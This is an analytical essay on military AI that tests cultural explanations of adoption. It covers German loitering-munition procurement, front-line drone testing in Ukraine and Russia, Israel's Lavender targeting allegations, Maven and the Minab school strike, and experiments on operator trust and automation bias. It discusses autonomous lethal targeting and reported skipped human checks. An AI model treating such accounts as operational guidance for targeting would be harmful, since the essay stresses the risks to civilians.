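A University of Tartu thesis, *Multi-layered discourse shaping military AI*, tests the cultural explanation by comparing Germany with Britain. It uses a "most similar systems" design, choosing two countries with comparable power and threats so that these cannot explain a difference between them. The thesis identifies the dominant public language about military AI in each country, then measures each country's practice by the number of its AI applications, expert assessments, and its specific instructions, policies and doctrines. Germany combined cautious language with limited practice, while Britain combined enthusiastic language with extensive practice. The thesis concludes that norms, ethics and identity explain this difference better than realism does.

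A comparison of two countries is limited evidence for that conclusion. Britain also has nuclear weapons, closer intelligence ties with the United States and more recent experience of war, and any of these might account for its lead. A bigger problem is that practice is measured by policies and doctrines, which are themselves official language. The supposed cause and its effect therefore overlap, a mild form of the circularity that Johnston objected to in Gray's work.

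Germany's practice has also changed. In 2025 the defence ministry signed its first two contracts for loitering munitions, drones with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. Table.Media's *AI in the military* (2025) noted that the ministry still had no strategy for military AI. According to Army Recognition, the ministry planned to skip the usual small-batch trials and send large numbers of the drones straight to front-line units for testing. In February 2026 parliament's budget committee approved much larger orders from two young companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, and in April it added Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, as a supplier. A German brigade in Lithuania will get the drones first.

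| Drone | Result of early trials | First order | Live-warhead trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing HX-2 | 17 successful flights out of 17 | About €270 million | Passed in November 2026 |
| Stark Virtus | No hits in four attempts | About €270 million | Passed in August 2026 |
| Rheinmetall FV-014 | No working demonstrator in time | About €300 million | Due later |

The early results, reported by the news site DroneXL (2026), seem to have had little effect on funding. Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat on the budget committee, told Defense News (2026) that "we want to treat everybody equally". The ministry had a better reason for having three suppliers, reported in DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*: one of them might never reach mass production.

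DroneXL also reports a briefing from Kyiv, disputed by Helsing, that Russian jamming had cut the HX-2's hit rate in Ukraine to 36%. A drone with that success rate would have about a 3 in 100 million chance of 17 successes in a row (0.36^17), so luck can't explain the difference. One of the figures is wrong, the German trials were much easier than conditions at the front, or a "successful flight" does not have to end in a hit. In the last case, the German result would be much less impressive than it looks.

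Parliament's conditions matter more than these early scores. Under the procurement papers, Helsing's contract could have grown to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion. The committee capped each at €1 billion and required a new vote for anything beyond that (Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*). The ministry may also buy series-produced drones only after the design has fully qualified, so the firm orders so far cover only munitions for testing (Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026)). The contracts also contain termination criteria and "innovation clauses" meant to keep the technology current. Development, testing and preparation for use partly overlap, according to a Bundeswehr text published as CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne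 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Germany is trying to save time through this overlap while still requiring full qualification before it buys in bulk.

The lawmakers justified the cap by warning of "billions in de facto budget commitments", which is a worry about money rather than about the use of force. The same committee votes on almost every large defence purchase. In November 2026 it cleared weapons for Heron TP drones at the same sitting as 16 field hospitals (Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026)). If restraint about force had produced the conditions, they would probably limit what the drones may attack or decide.

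The defence ministry's separate AI concept, BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), does contain such limits. It took effect six weeks after the February vote. Specialists from outside the development team must validate each system, and again after any retraining. High-risk systems must pass a set of tests without a single failure. No system may enter service without a permit, and weapons also need a legal review. For weapons with autonomous functions, people must set the target types, area and duration of each mission.

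Under the same concept, staff are to enable responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it. The concept also defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly, as weapons intended for use solely against people and free of all human influence, so a munition built to find and attack tanks could not qualify. The ministry would still require human control of that munition, but Germany shares the wording of this requirement with France, which has no comparable tradition of restraint.

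The threat from Russia explains most of what Germany has bought. The purchases followed the invasion of Ukraine, and the first drones will go to the brigade nearest Russia. Culture better explains the delay before that. Britain had flown armed drones since 2008, while Germany, which also had troops in Afghanistan, spent those years debating whether to do so. By 2026 that debate had faded. IMI (2026), an antimilitarist research group, complained that politicians barely discussed what it saw as a historic break and that the public argument was about whether the drones worked. The invasion may have been one of the severe shocks that Gray says can change a culture, but this explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted the change.

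### Drones tested at the front

Russia and Ukraine both jam the radio links between small drones and their pilots. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs the video. Developers on both sides have therefore added software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The units and manufacturers that supply such figures may have exaggerated the gain, but it is large enough that a real improvement is believable.

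Ukraine tests drones mainly by using them in combat. A developer gives a few to a brigade, receives video and complaints, and changes the software, sometimes within days. Brave1, a government technology programme, connects developers with units and runs an online market where units order equipment, partly with points they earn by uploading video of confirmed hits (a destroyed tank has been worth 40). Units stop ordering a drone that keeps missing, even if no test office has rejected it.

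This system measures success better than failure. A crew will upload video of the drone that burned a tank but has no reason to upload video of the nine that hit trees, so the points are a better measure of the number of hits than of the hit rate. They provide almost no information about drones that attack civilians or friendly troops. Ruling out rare errors takes thousands of trials under known conditions. Drones have flown thousands of missions at the front, but nobody recorded the conditions of most of them.

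Russia began the war with slow state procurement, and volunteers built or bought many of its small drones. In 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubikon, a centre that tests new drones in combat, trains crews and spreads the methods that work. Some Russian designs automate more than terminal guidance. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself, using an American Nvidia module on a Chinese circuit board.

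Two opposing armies now test drones in much the same way, at the front and in short cycles, with users judging the results. Neither did this before 2022, and their traditions have not changed since, which is the best evidence that the pressure of war is responsible. A drone that nobody has updated for a few months stops working when the enemy changes frequencies, whatever the army's command philosophy. Russia turned to tactical software such as Svod for similar reasons.

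Some of the convergence has other causes. Each side examines the drones it captures, and both buy Chinese parts. Russian units began using drones steered through a long optical fibre in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed within months, which looks more like copying than independent invention. The contrast in command traditions was also smaller than it sounds, because many senior Ukrainian officers trained in the Soviet system or under people who had.

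Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable resist jamming without any autonomy, though the cable limits their range. They are a reason not to assume that war naturally leads to more military AI. An army under pressure wants drones that reach their targets, and will buy autonomy only where a cheaper solution falls short.

The two armies still spread new ideas differently. Ukrainian units choose from a market, whereas the Russian ministry identifies successful methods and distributes them through Rubikon. The Russian approach fits the country's centralised tradition fairly well. It seems that war determined what both armies changed and how fast, while tradition had some influence over who organised the changes.

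### Israel's targeting systems

Israel used AI in combat before its latest war in Gaza. *The Ultimate Human-Machine Fusion?* mentions an AI-controlled drone swarm there in May 2021. By then the military also had a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the General Staff, said in 2023 that it produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

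The most detailed allegations concern Lavender, a system that lists people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, about two weeks into the war staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time, and the army then approved its wide use. From then on, they said, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

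If the 90% figure held for the whole list, Lavender misidentified about 3,700 of those people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so these figures are not counts of strikes. By the standards of military testing, the sample check was a real test with a measured error rate, but commanders reportedly accepted a strikingly high level of error afterwards.

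The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. This conflicts with the officers' account less than it seems to, because the officers were describing what they did under pressure to produce more targets, not what the military's rules required. No independent body has examined the system and its records, so the figures remain allegations from people who were there.

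Superiors authorised most of the reported short cuts, whereas Adamsky's account of Israeli improvisation would suggest that junior officers took them on their own initiative. The army approved the use of Lavender's lists, and *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that might kill up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said that its forces had obeyed the law. The threat explanation predicts such a sudden change of rules after an attack. Improvisation may help to explain why Israel had such software ready so early, although a rich country with frequent wars and a large technology industry might have had it anyway.

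### Maven and the Minab school

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but let its contract lapse after employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor. Today's Maven Smart System combines satellite pictures, sensor data and intelligence reports to help staff find and assign targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. *Newsweek* reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

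On the first day of that war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The school and the site next to it had been part of the same naval complex of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A person familiar with the assessment said that US Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*). Estimates of the death toll range from 157 (a UN mission) to 182 (Iranian state media). In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame, and by late November the Pentagon had published no findings.

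AI's part in the strike is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites that report alongside retired general David Petraeus's belief that a person made the final decision. Both could easily be true. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, if any.

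If the database still listed the school as part of a naval base, Maven could have recommended it while working as designed, and a test that used the same database would have counted the recommendation as correct. The remaining safeguard was for a person to recheck the target. According to CNN's sources, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that outdated imagery was common but was only the starting point for a targeter's work. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

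Speed can cause harm even when the software adds no errors of its own. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets where 1 in 100 entries is out of date, ten are wrong. A careful second check that catches four in five of these leaves two. If commanders skip the check to keep up the pace, they hit all ten, five times as many wrong places, even though a human has approved every strike. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not ensure human control (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

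Both the Israeli and American militaries maintain that people decide, and insiders in both describe checks being rushed or skipped as the number of targets grew. Adamsky does not describe American officers as sharing Israel's informality, and their written procedures are far more detailed. Because the traditions differ so much, the similarity suggests that operational tempo explains the shortcuts better than a culture of improvisation does.

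Tempo only partly explains the Minab strike. An official told CNN that the failures behind it went back years (KEYT), so some of them happened in peacetime. Staff cuts were also to blame, according to Bloomberg's account of the unpublished inquiry, as relayed in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Before the war, the Pentagon had shrunk its office for protecting civilians, much as it had shrunk its test office.

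Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Adding more software after an accident that involved software looks like the American faith in technology that Adamsky describes. It may also be sensible, since machines are well suited to comparing an old map with a recent satellite picture. But if CNN's sources are right, the old platform warned its users and they carried on, so a better warning will help only if commanders give someone time to act on it.

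### When the supplier sets the limits

Contracts can also limit what AI may do. Germany's government told parliament that it uses contracts to influence how its suppliers train their AI. In the United States, a supplier tried to restrain the government. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for contracts that allow any lawful use, and in late February Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued the government in March.

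The two sides disagreed partly about evidence and partly about authority. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose targets with no human involved, a claim that testing could in principle settle. The Pentagon answered that it would obey the law and that a vendor could not dictate how it fought. Both positions have some merit, since a manufacturer usually knows its product's weaknesses best and a military cannot plan a war around a company that might switch off part of its software.

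Neither side could leave quickly. Trump's order allowed six months to remove Claude, and the military reportedly used it in the strikes that began the next day. Anthropic's limits dealt with machines that decide alone, so they would not have protected the school in Minab if, as officials and Petraeus suggest, a person approved the target. The known failures involved people who relied on old data.

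Whether such limits work also depends on what competitors do. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, accepting all lawful uses while, by its own account, keeping similar restrictions. Google's departure from Maven in 2018 had not stopped that project. But suppliers sometimes do have an effect. In September 2025, after reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians, Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli military unit was using.

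Strategic culture does not obviously explain any of this, because the theory concerns a state's security community, which has not traditionally included software engineers. Regime type explains it better. An American company can publicly refuse its government and sue if the government retaliates, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese or Russian supplier doing the same.

### A command for autonomous warfare

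On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. According to a memo obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon plans to consult Congress on the command's authorities by the end of December, send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command partly working by 1 October. Creating the command requires legislation, but under the memo the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" without a new law.

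The plan departs from the American habit of leaving innovation to the separate services, because the command would have its own "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Special Operations Command, which Congress created in the 1980s and gave its own buying powers, is a precedent. Ukraine also set up a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025, so imitation of armies at war explains the idea at least as well as anything in the American tradition.

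The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", meaning making the enemy spend more than the United States does. How the command will test what it buys is not yet public, and this will matter a good deal if the same headquarters both chooses the drones and judges them. Progress may be slower than the timetable suggests. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, a paper by a writer who has served as an Army aviation officer, predicts that AI will spread less easily in physical autonomous systems than it has in intelligence analysis and decision support. American practice so far fits that prediction, since the military has already used Maven to help run a war and the drone command still has no commander.

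### Chinese tenders

China's military advertises many of its less secret purchases online, and these notices are the best public evidence of what it wants from AI. In a 2025 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. About 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were among the biggest winners, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts were firms that reported no state ownership.

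The market is more scattered than one would expect of a military directed from the top. A cultural theorist could reply that the leadership sets the concept and lets many offices buy the parts. The notices cannot settle this, since they record who bought something but seldom why. The United States, Germany and Ukraine have also turned to a range of private suppliers, which is to be expected if the useful technology now comes from commercial companies everywhere.

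The public notices leave out most of what matters for testing. They omit secret programmes, which presumably include the most important weapons. Researchers find AI projects by keyword, so they may count an ordinary database described as "intelligent" and miss an AI system whose notice lacks the keywords. An award notice shows that someone won a contract, but reveals little about whether the product passed its acceptance test or what happened if it failed. The notices contain nothing comparable to the German record of trials, caps and conditions. In November 2024, for example, the Chinese military invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters, which found the tender, could not establish whether anyone had delivered them.

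## How far operators, officers and the public trust military AI

Purchase records don't show how far crews trust a system. Even after an army has bought, tested and received it, crews may leave it switched off because they don't believe it works, or rely on it far more than its test results justify.

Trust is hard to study because the word covers several things, including approval, stated trust and reliance. Suppose an army issues the tank-finder from the earlier example to a gunner. The gunner may approve of the army having it, since the enemy has something similar, but express distrust by telling a researcher that the software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. Despite that statement, the same gunner may rely on the software at four in the morning, firing without a second look when the screen marks a shape as a tank.

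Researchers can use surveys to ask about approval and trust, but people are poor at predicting how they will behave when they are tired or rushed, so measuring reliance requires watching them make decisions. To measure over-reliance, researchers also have to know when the machine was wrong, since a gunner who follows ten correct alarms in a row might be checking all of them or none.

In experiments with the American public, reported in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) divided stated trust into belief in a system's reliability and the kind of trust that people place in one another. Stated trust can also be misleading when comparing countries. Americans generally trust AI less than Chinese people do, according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), yet they often accept a chatbot's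 wrong answers. Opinions alone would therefore suggest that Americans are the more careful users, which may not be true.

### What the public accepts

In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

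| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Advises during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests options for attack |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

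In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention. Even so, that system's average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). The question described it as a defence system, which may have made it sound more acceptable than a weapon sent to find and attack targets.

The strongest predictor of support was how highly people rated AI's benefits to society. For each extra point on that rating, their average support for the six uses was 0.45 points higher. Hawkish views on military force came second, at 0.17 points. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to average support for the six uses, though it did lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system. People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive, the opposite of what the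 researchers expected. They may want their own country to have a dangerous technology if its rivals will have it too, but the survey can't confirm that.

National differences were modest. About 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. On the seven-point scale, a country's average was typically about 0.3 points from the overall average, while a person was typically about 1.25 points from their own country's average. If one country is 0.3 points above the overall average, another is 0.3 points below it, and answers are roughly bell-shaped, a random person from the first would be more supportive than a random person from the second only about 62% of the time.

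Differences in people's attitudes, such as optimism about AI and hawkishness, accounted for almost half of the variation between countries. Culture may still have shaped those attitudes, because a country's history may have made its people optimistic about technology. Comparing countries is also difficult because their people may use a rating scale differently. Jungherr and colleagues found that national averages were properly comparable only when they treated the lethal and non-lethal uses separately, but the 5% figure combines all six uses.

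Support for military AI was higher in China and Taiwan, and it differed less there between lethal and non-lethal uses. Regime type can't easily explain this, because Taiwan is a democracy and China is a dictatorship. Their shared cultural inheritance could explain it, but so could enthusiasm for AI in two societies that make much of the world's electronics.

Threat explains some of the results. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, but only by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust. Distrust of China had no clear effect anywhere, even in Taiwan, where threat would be most likely to produce one.

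The survey suggests that public opinion leaves most governments considerable freedom to use military AI, at least while a person approves each attack. But it left out Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, so it provides no evidence on Russian deference to superiors or Israeli faith in methods that worked in the last war. Its respondents were also members of the general public, and two countries' general staffs could differ sharply even if their citizens agree.

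### Following a machine's advice

An earlier experiment, run in 2022 and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023), came closer to measuring reliance. About 9,000 adults from nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States) had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

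People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that this group changed their answer after the AI's advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. The researchers attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits.

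The curve shows how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. In practice rounds they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is also little help in comparing nations, though it included Russia and Japan. Horowitz and Kahn adjusted for each person's country but gave no separate results by country, and they sampled only city dwellers in Russia and China.

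*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later used the same task to test 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, in May 2025. It compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilian group. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When only the rounds in which it was wrong are counted, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

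This result could not have been predicted from stated trust in AI, on which cadets scored 0.61 and the public 0.59 on an index from 0 to 1. On individual questions, cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers, and much less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Testing also influenced cadets more. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public's two figures were almost identical. If soldiers behaved like the public sample, thorough testing would do little to change how much they relied on a system.

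Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than over-reliance. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and AI gave the advice in about four rounds out of nine, so they had roughly 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. The study counts 1,592, close to that total.

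The difference in over-reliance does not have this flaw, but its cause is uncertain. West Point both selects its cadets and trains them to work with AI. The cadets also did much better in practice (77% correct against 52%), took the test three years later than the comparison group, and were American, while the comparison group came from nine countries. Comparing them only with young Americans would have removed at least the effect of nationality, though it might have left only about 80 people.

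### Officers who support what they don't trust

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has studied more senior officers. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services choose their future generals and admirals. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes the first of two experiments. Each officer read about a military technology that used AI. Four of the five groups read a description that specified whether the technology served battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine had oversight, while the fifth read one without these details. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it, each from 1 to 5.

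Compared with the fifth group, trust was 18.8% lower when a machine oversaw strategic decisions and 10.5% lower when humans did. But support for machines in charge of battlefield decisions was about 6.5% higher than in the fifth group, and significantly higher than trust in the same machines. Lushenko concludes that officers may feel obliged to accept a way of fighting that goes against their preferences.

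Officers' support for buying machines they do not fully trust may be less paradoxical than it seems. An officer who expects a robot to fail four times in ten could sensibly support buying it if the alternative is to send a platoon. The gap between support and trust is still a practical problem, because a service could buy thousands of machines with its officers' approval and then find that those officers hesitate to use them.

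In a second experiment, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examined what raises or lowers trust. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each rated nine scenarios that randomly combined features of the technology, such as its precision, autonomy and purpose, with results such as the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control.

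International regulation raised trust by 0.09, and Lushenko stresses this result. But average trust was almost the same under American regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67), so officers may care mainly that somebody regulates the technology. Whether China or Russia had adopted it made no clear difference to trust. In the first experiment, officers who thought that rivals' adoption forced America to adopt the technology too were more trusting, but that was only a correlation. The result for Chinese and Russian adoption is better evidence, and it counts against the idea that foreign competition makes officers trust AI.

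Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use something because one expects it to perform reliably. But the scenarios told officers the outcome, including how many civilians had died, before asking whether they trusted the technology. An officer who gave a low rating might have been condemning the result rather than predicting the machine's performance. The experiment was about strategic decisions in principle, but its scenarios described a new army technology in a large war, and some involved strikes. The officers were volunteers at two colleges and do not represent the whole American military.

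Comparable work outside the United States is scarce. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, which found that senior British officers weighed much the same considerations. This is weak evidence that culture is unimportant, since Britain is one of America's closest allies. Lushenko says that researchers lack evidence on how cultural differences affect military trust. No similar experiment with Chinese or Russian officers seems to have been published. Chinese experts have expressed many doubts about AI in journals, but those doubts do not show how they would respond to an alarm.

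### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis allow a comparison of real operators within one country. Both systems use radar to track aircraft and missiles, software to help identify them, and interceptors to shoot them down, Patriot from land and Aegis from ships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems function by function. In both, operators can identify each radar track themselves or leave that to the software. They can also let the system fire at anything that meets set criteria unless someone stops it. The Army and Navy used these options very differently.

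The US Army tended to trust the Patriot missile defence system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Critics later said that the army's training relied more on rote drills than on judgement. Crews also knew Patriot's good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, though later analyses questioned how many Iraqi missiles it had stopped.

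During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it. In 2005, a Pentagon advisory board attributed these accidents to a chain of human and machine failures and criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. In at least some cases, a person approved an attack on a target that the system had misidentified.

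John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its settings, because the crew lacks the knowledge to overrule it. He also argued that people are bad at watching such a system for long periods while nothing happens and then intervening within seconds, as the job requires.

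Training is harder to get right because reliable machines make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system improves from 10% errors to 2%, while its operators go from catching four errors in five to catching none. Errors then get through at the same 2% rate as before, although engineers have made the software five times better. (These figures are invented.)

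The Patriot crews were doing what their guidance and drills had taught them, so it is not clear that their trust in the machine came from a mistaken belief about it. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders rather than with an operator's bias. They apply similar reasoning to Lavender's use in Gaza, which they think is explained by the level of confidence commanders accepted. They think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to check its suggestions were probably wrong. A survey of operators' attitudes could miss such causes.

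The navy tended to trust people over machines. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might well be faulty and told crews to have other aircraft take a look. Despite this distrust of the equipment, the manual added that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

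The navy's approach had already failed badly. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS *Stark* the year before. The crew expected an attack and seem to have mistaken the airliner for one. Greater human control made this accident possible, though the accidents in 2003 might have been prevented if the operators had been more sceptical.

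People in both services confirmed mistaken attacks, so a rule requiring a person to confirm each attack is not enough to prevent them. A handful of accidents over several decades cannot show which approach is safer.

### What is left for national culture

Adamsky's account of American culture predicts that the navy will trust machines more than the army does. But the army relied more on automation with Patriot, while the navy relied more on its sailors with Aegis. The navy may still have been keener to buy technology, but if so, keenness to buy machines is a poor guide to how much a service will rely on them. Bloomfield's idea of competing subcultures could accommodate the difference, but would not have predicted it.

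Organisational culture seems to explain the difference better than national culture does, though the two services also have different jobs. Patriot crews prepare for ballistic missiles that arrive within minutes, while a warship may spend months among airliners and fishing boats without firing. But ships also have to stop fast missiles, and Aegis has an automatic mode for that, so their jobs explain only part of the difference. Training and official guidance explain more, and a service can change both much faster than a country can change its culture.

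The two services both accept that a machine may fire by itself while a person watches. National culture might still explain what they have in common, but this function isn't distinctively American, because every foreign buyer of Patriot receives it with the equipment.

Timing could also explain differences in trust between countries. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, people often overestimate a technology early in its life, which can lead to automation bias. If one country adopts a system five years before another, their operators may be at different stages of enthusiasm and disappointment when surveyed at the same time, and researchers could mistake that for a difference in culture.

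Japan would make a good test, because it operates both Patriot and Aegis. No figures seem to be public, but suppose American crews leave 80% of identifications to the software on Patriot and 20% on Aegis, while Japanese crews leave 70% and 10%. The choice of system would then account for a difference of 60 points and nationality for only 10. A researcher who compared American Aegis crews with Japanese Patriot crews would wrongly conclude that the Japanese trust machines far more than Americans do, although Japanese crews trust the software slightly less on each system.
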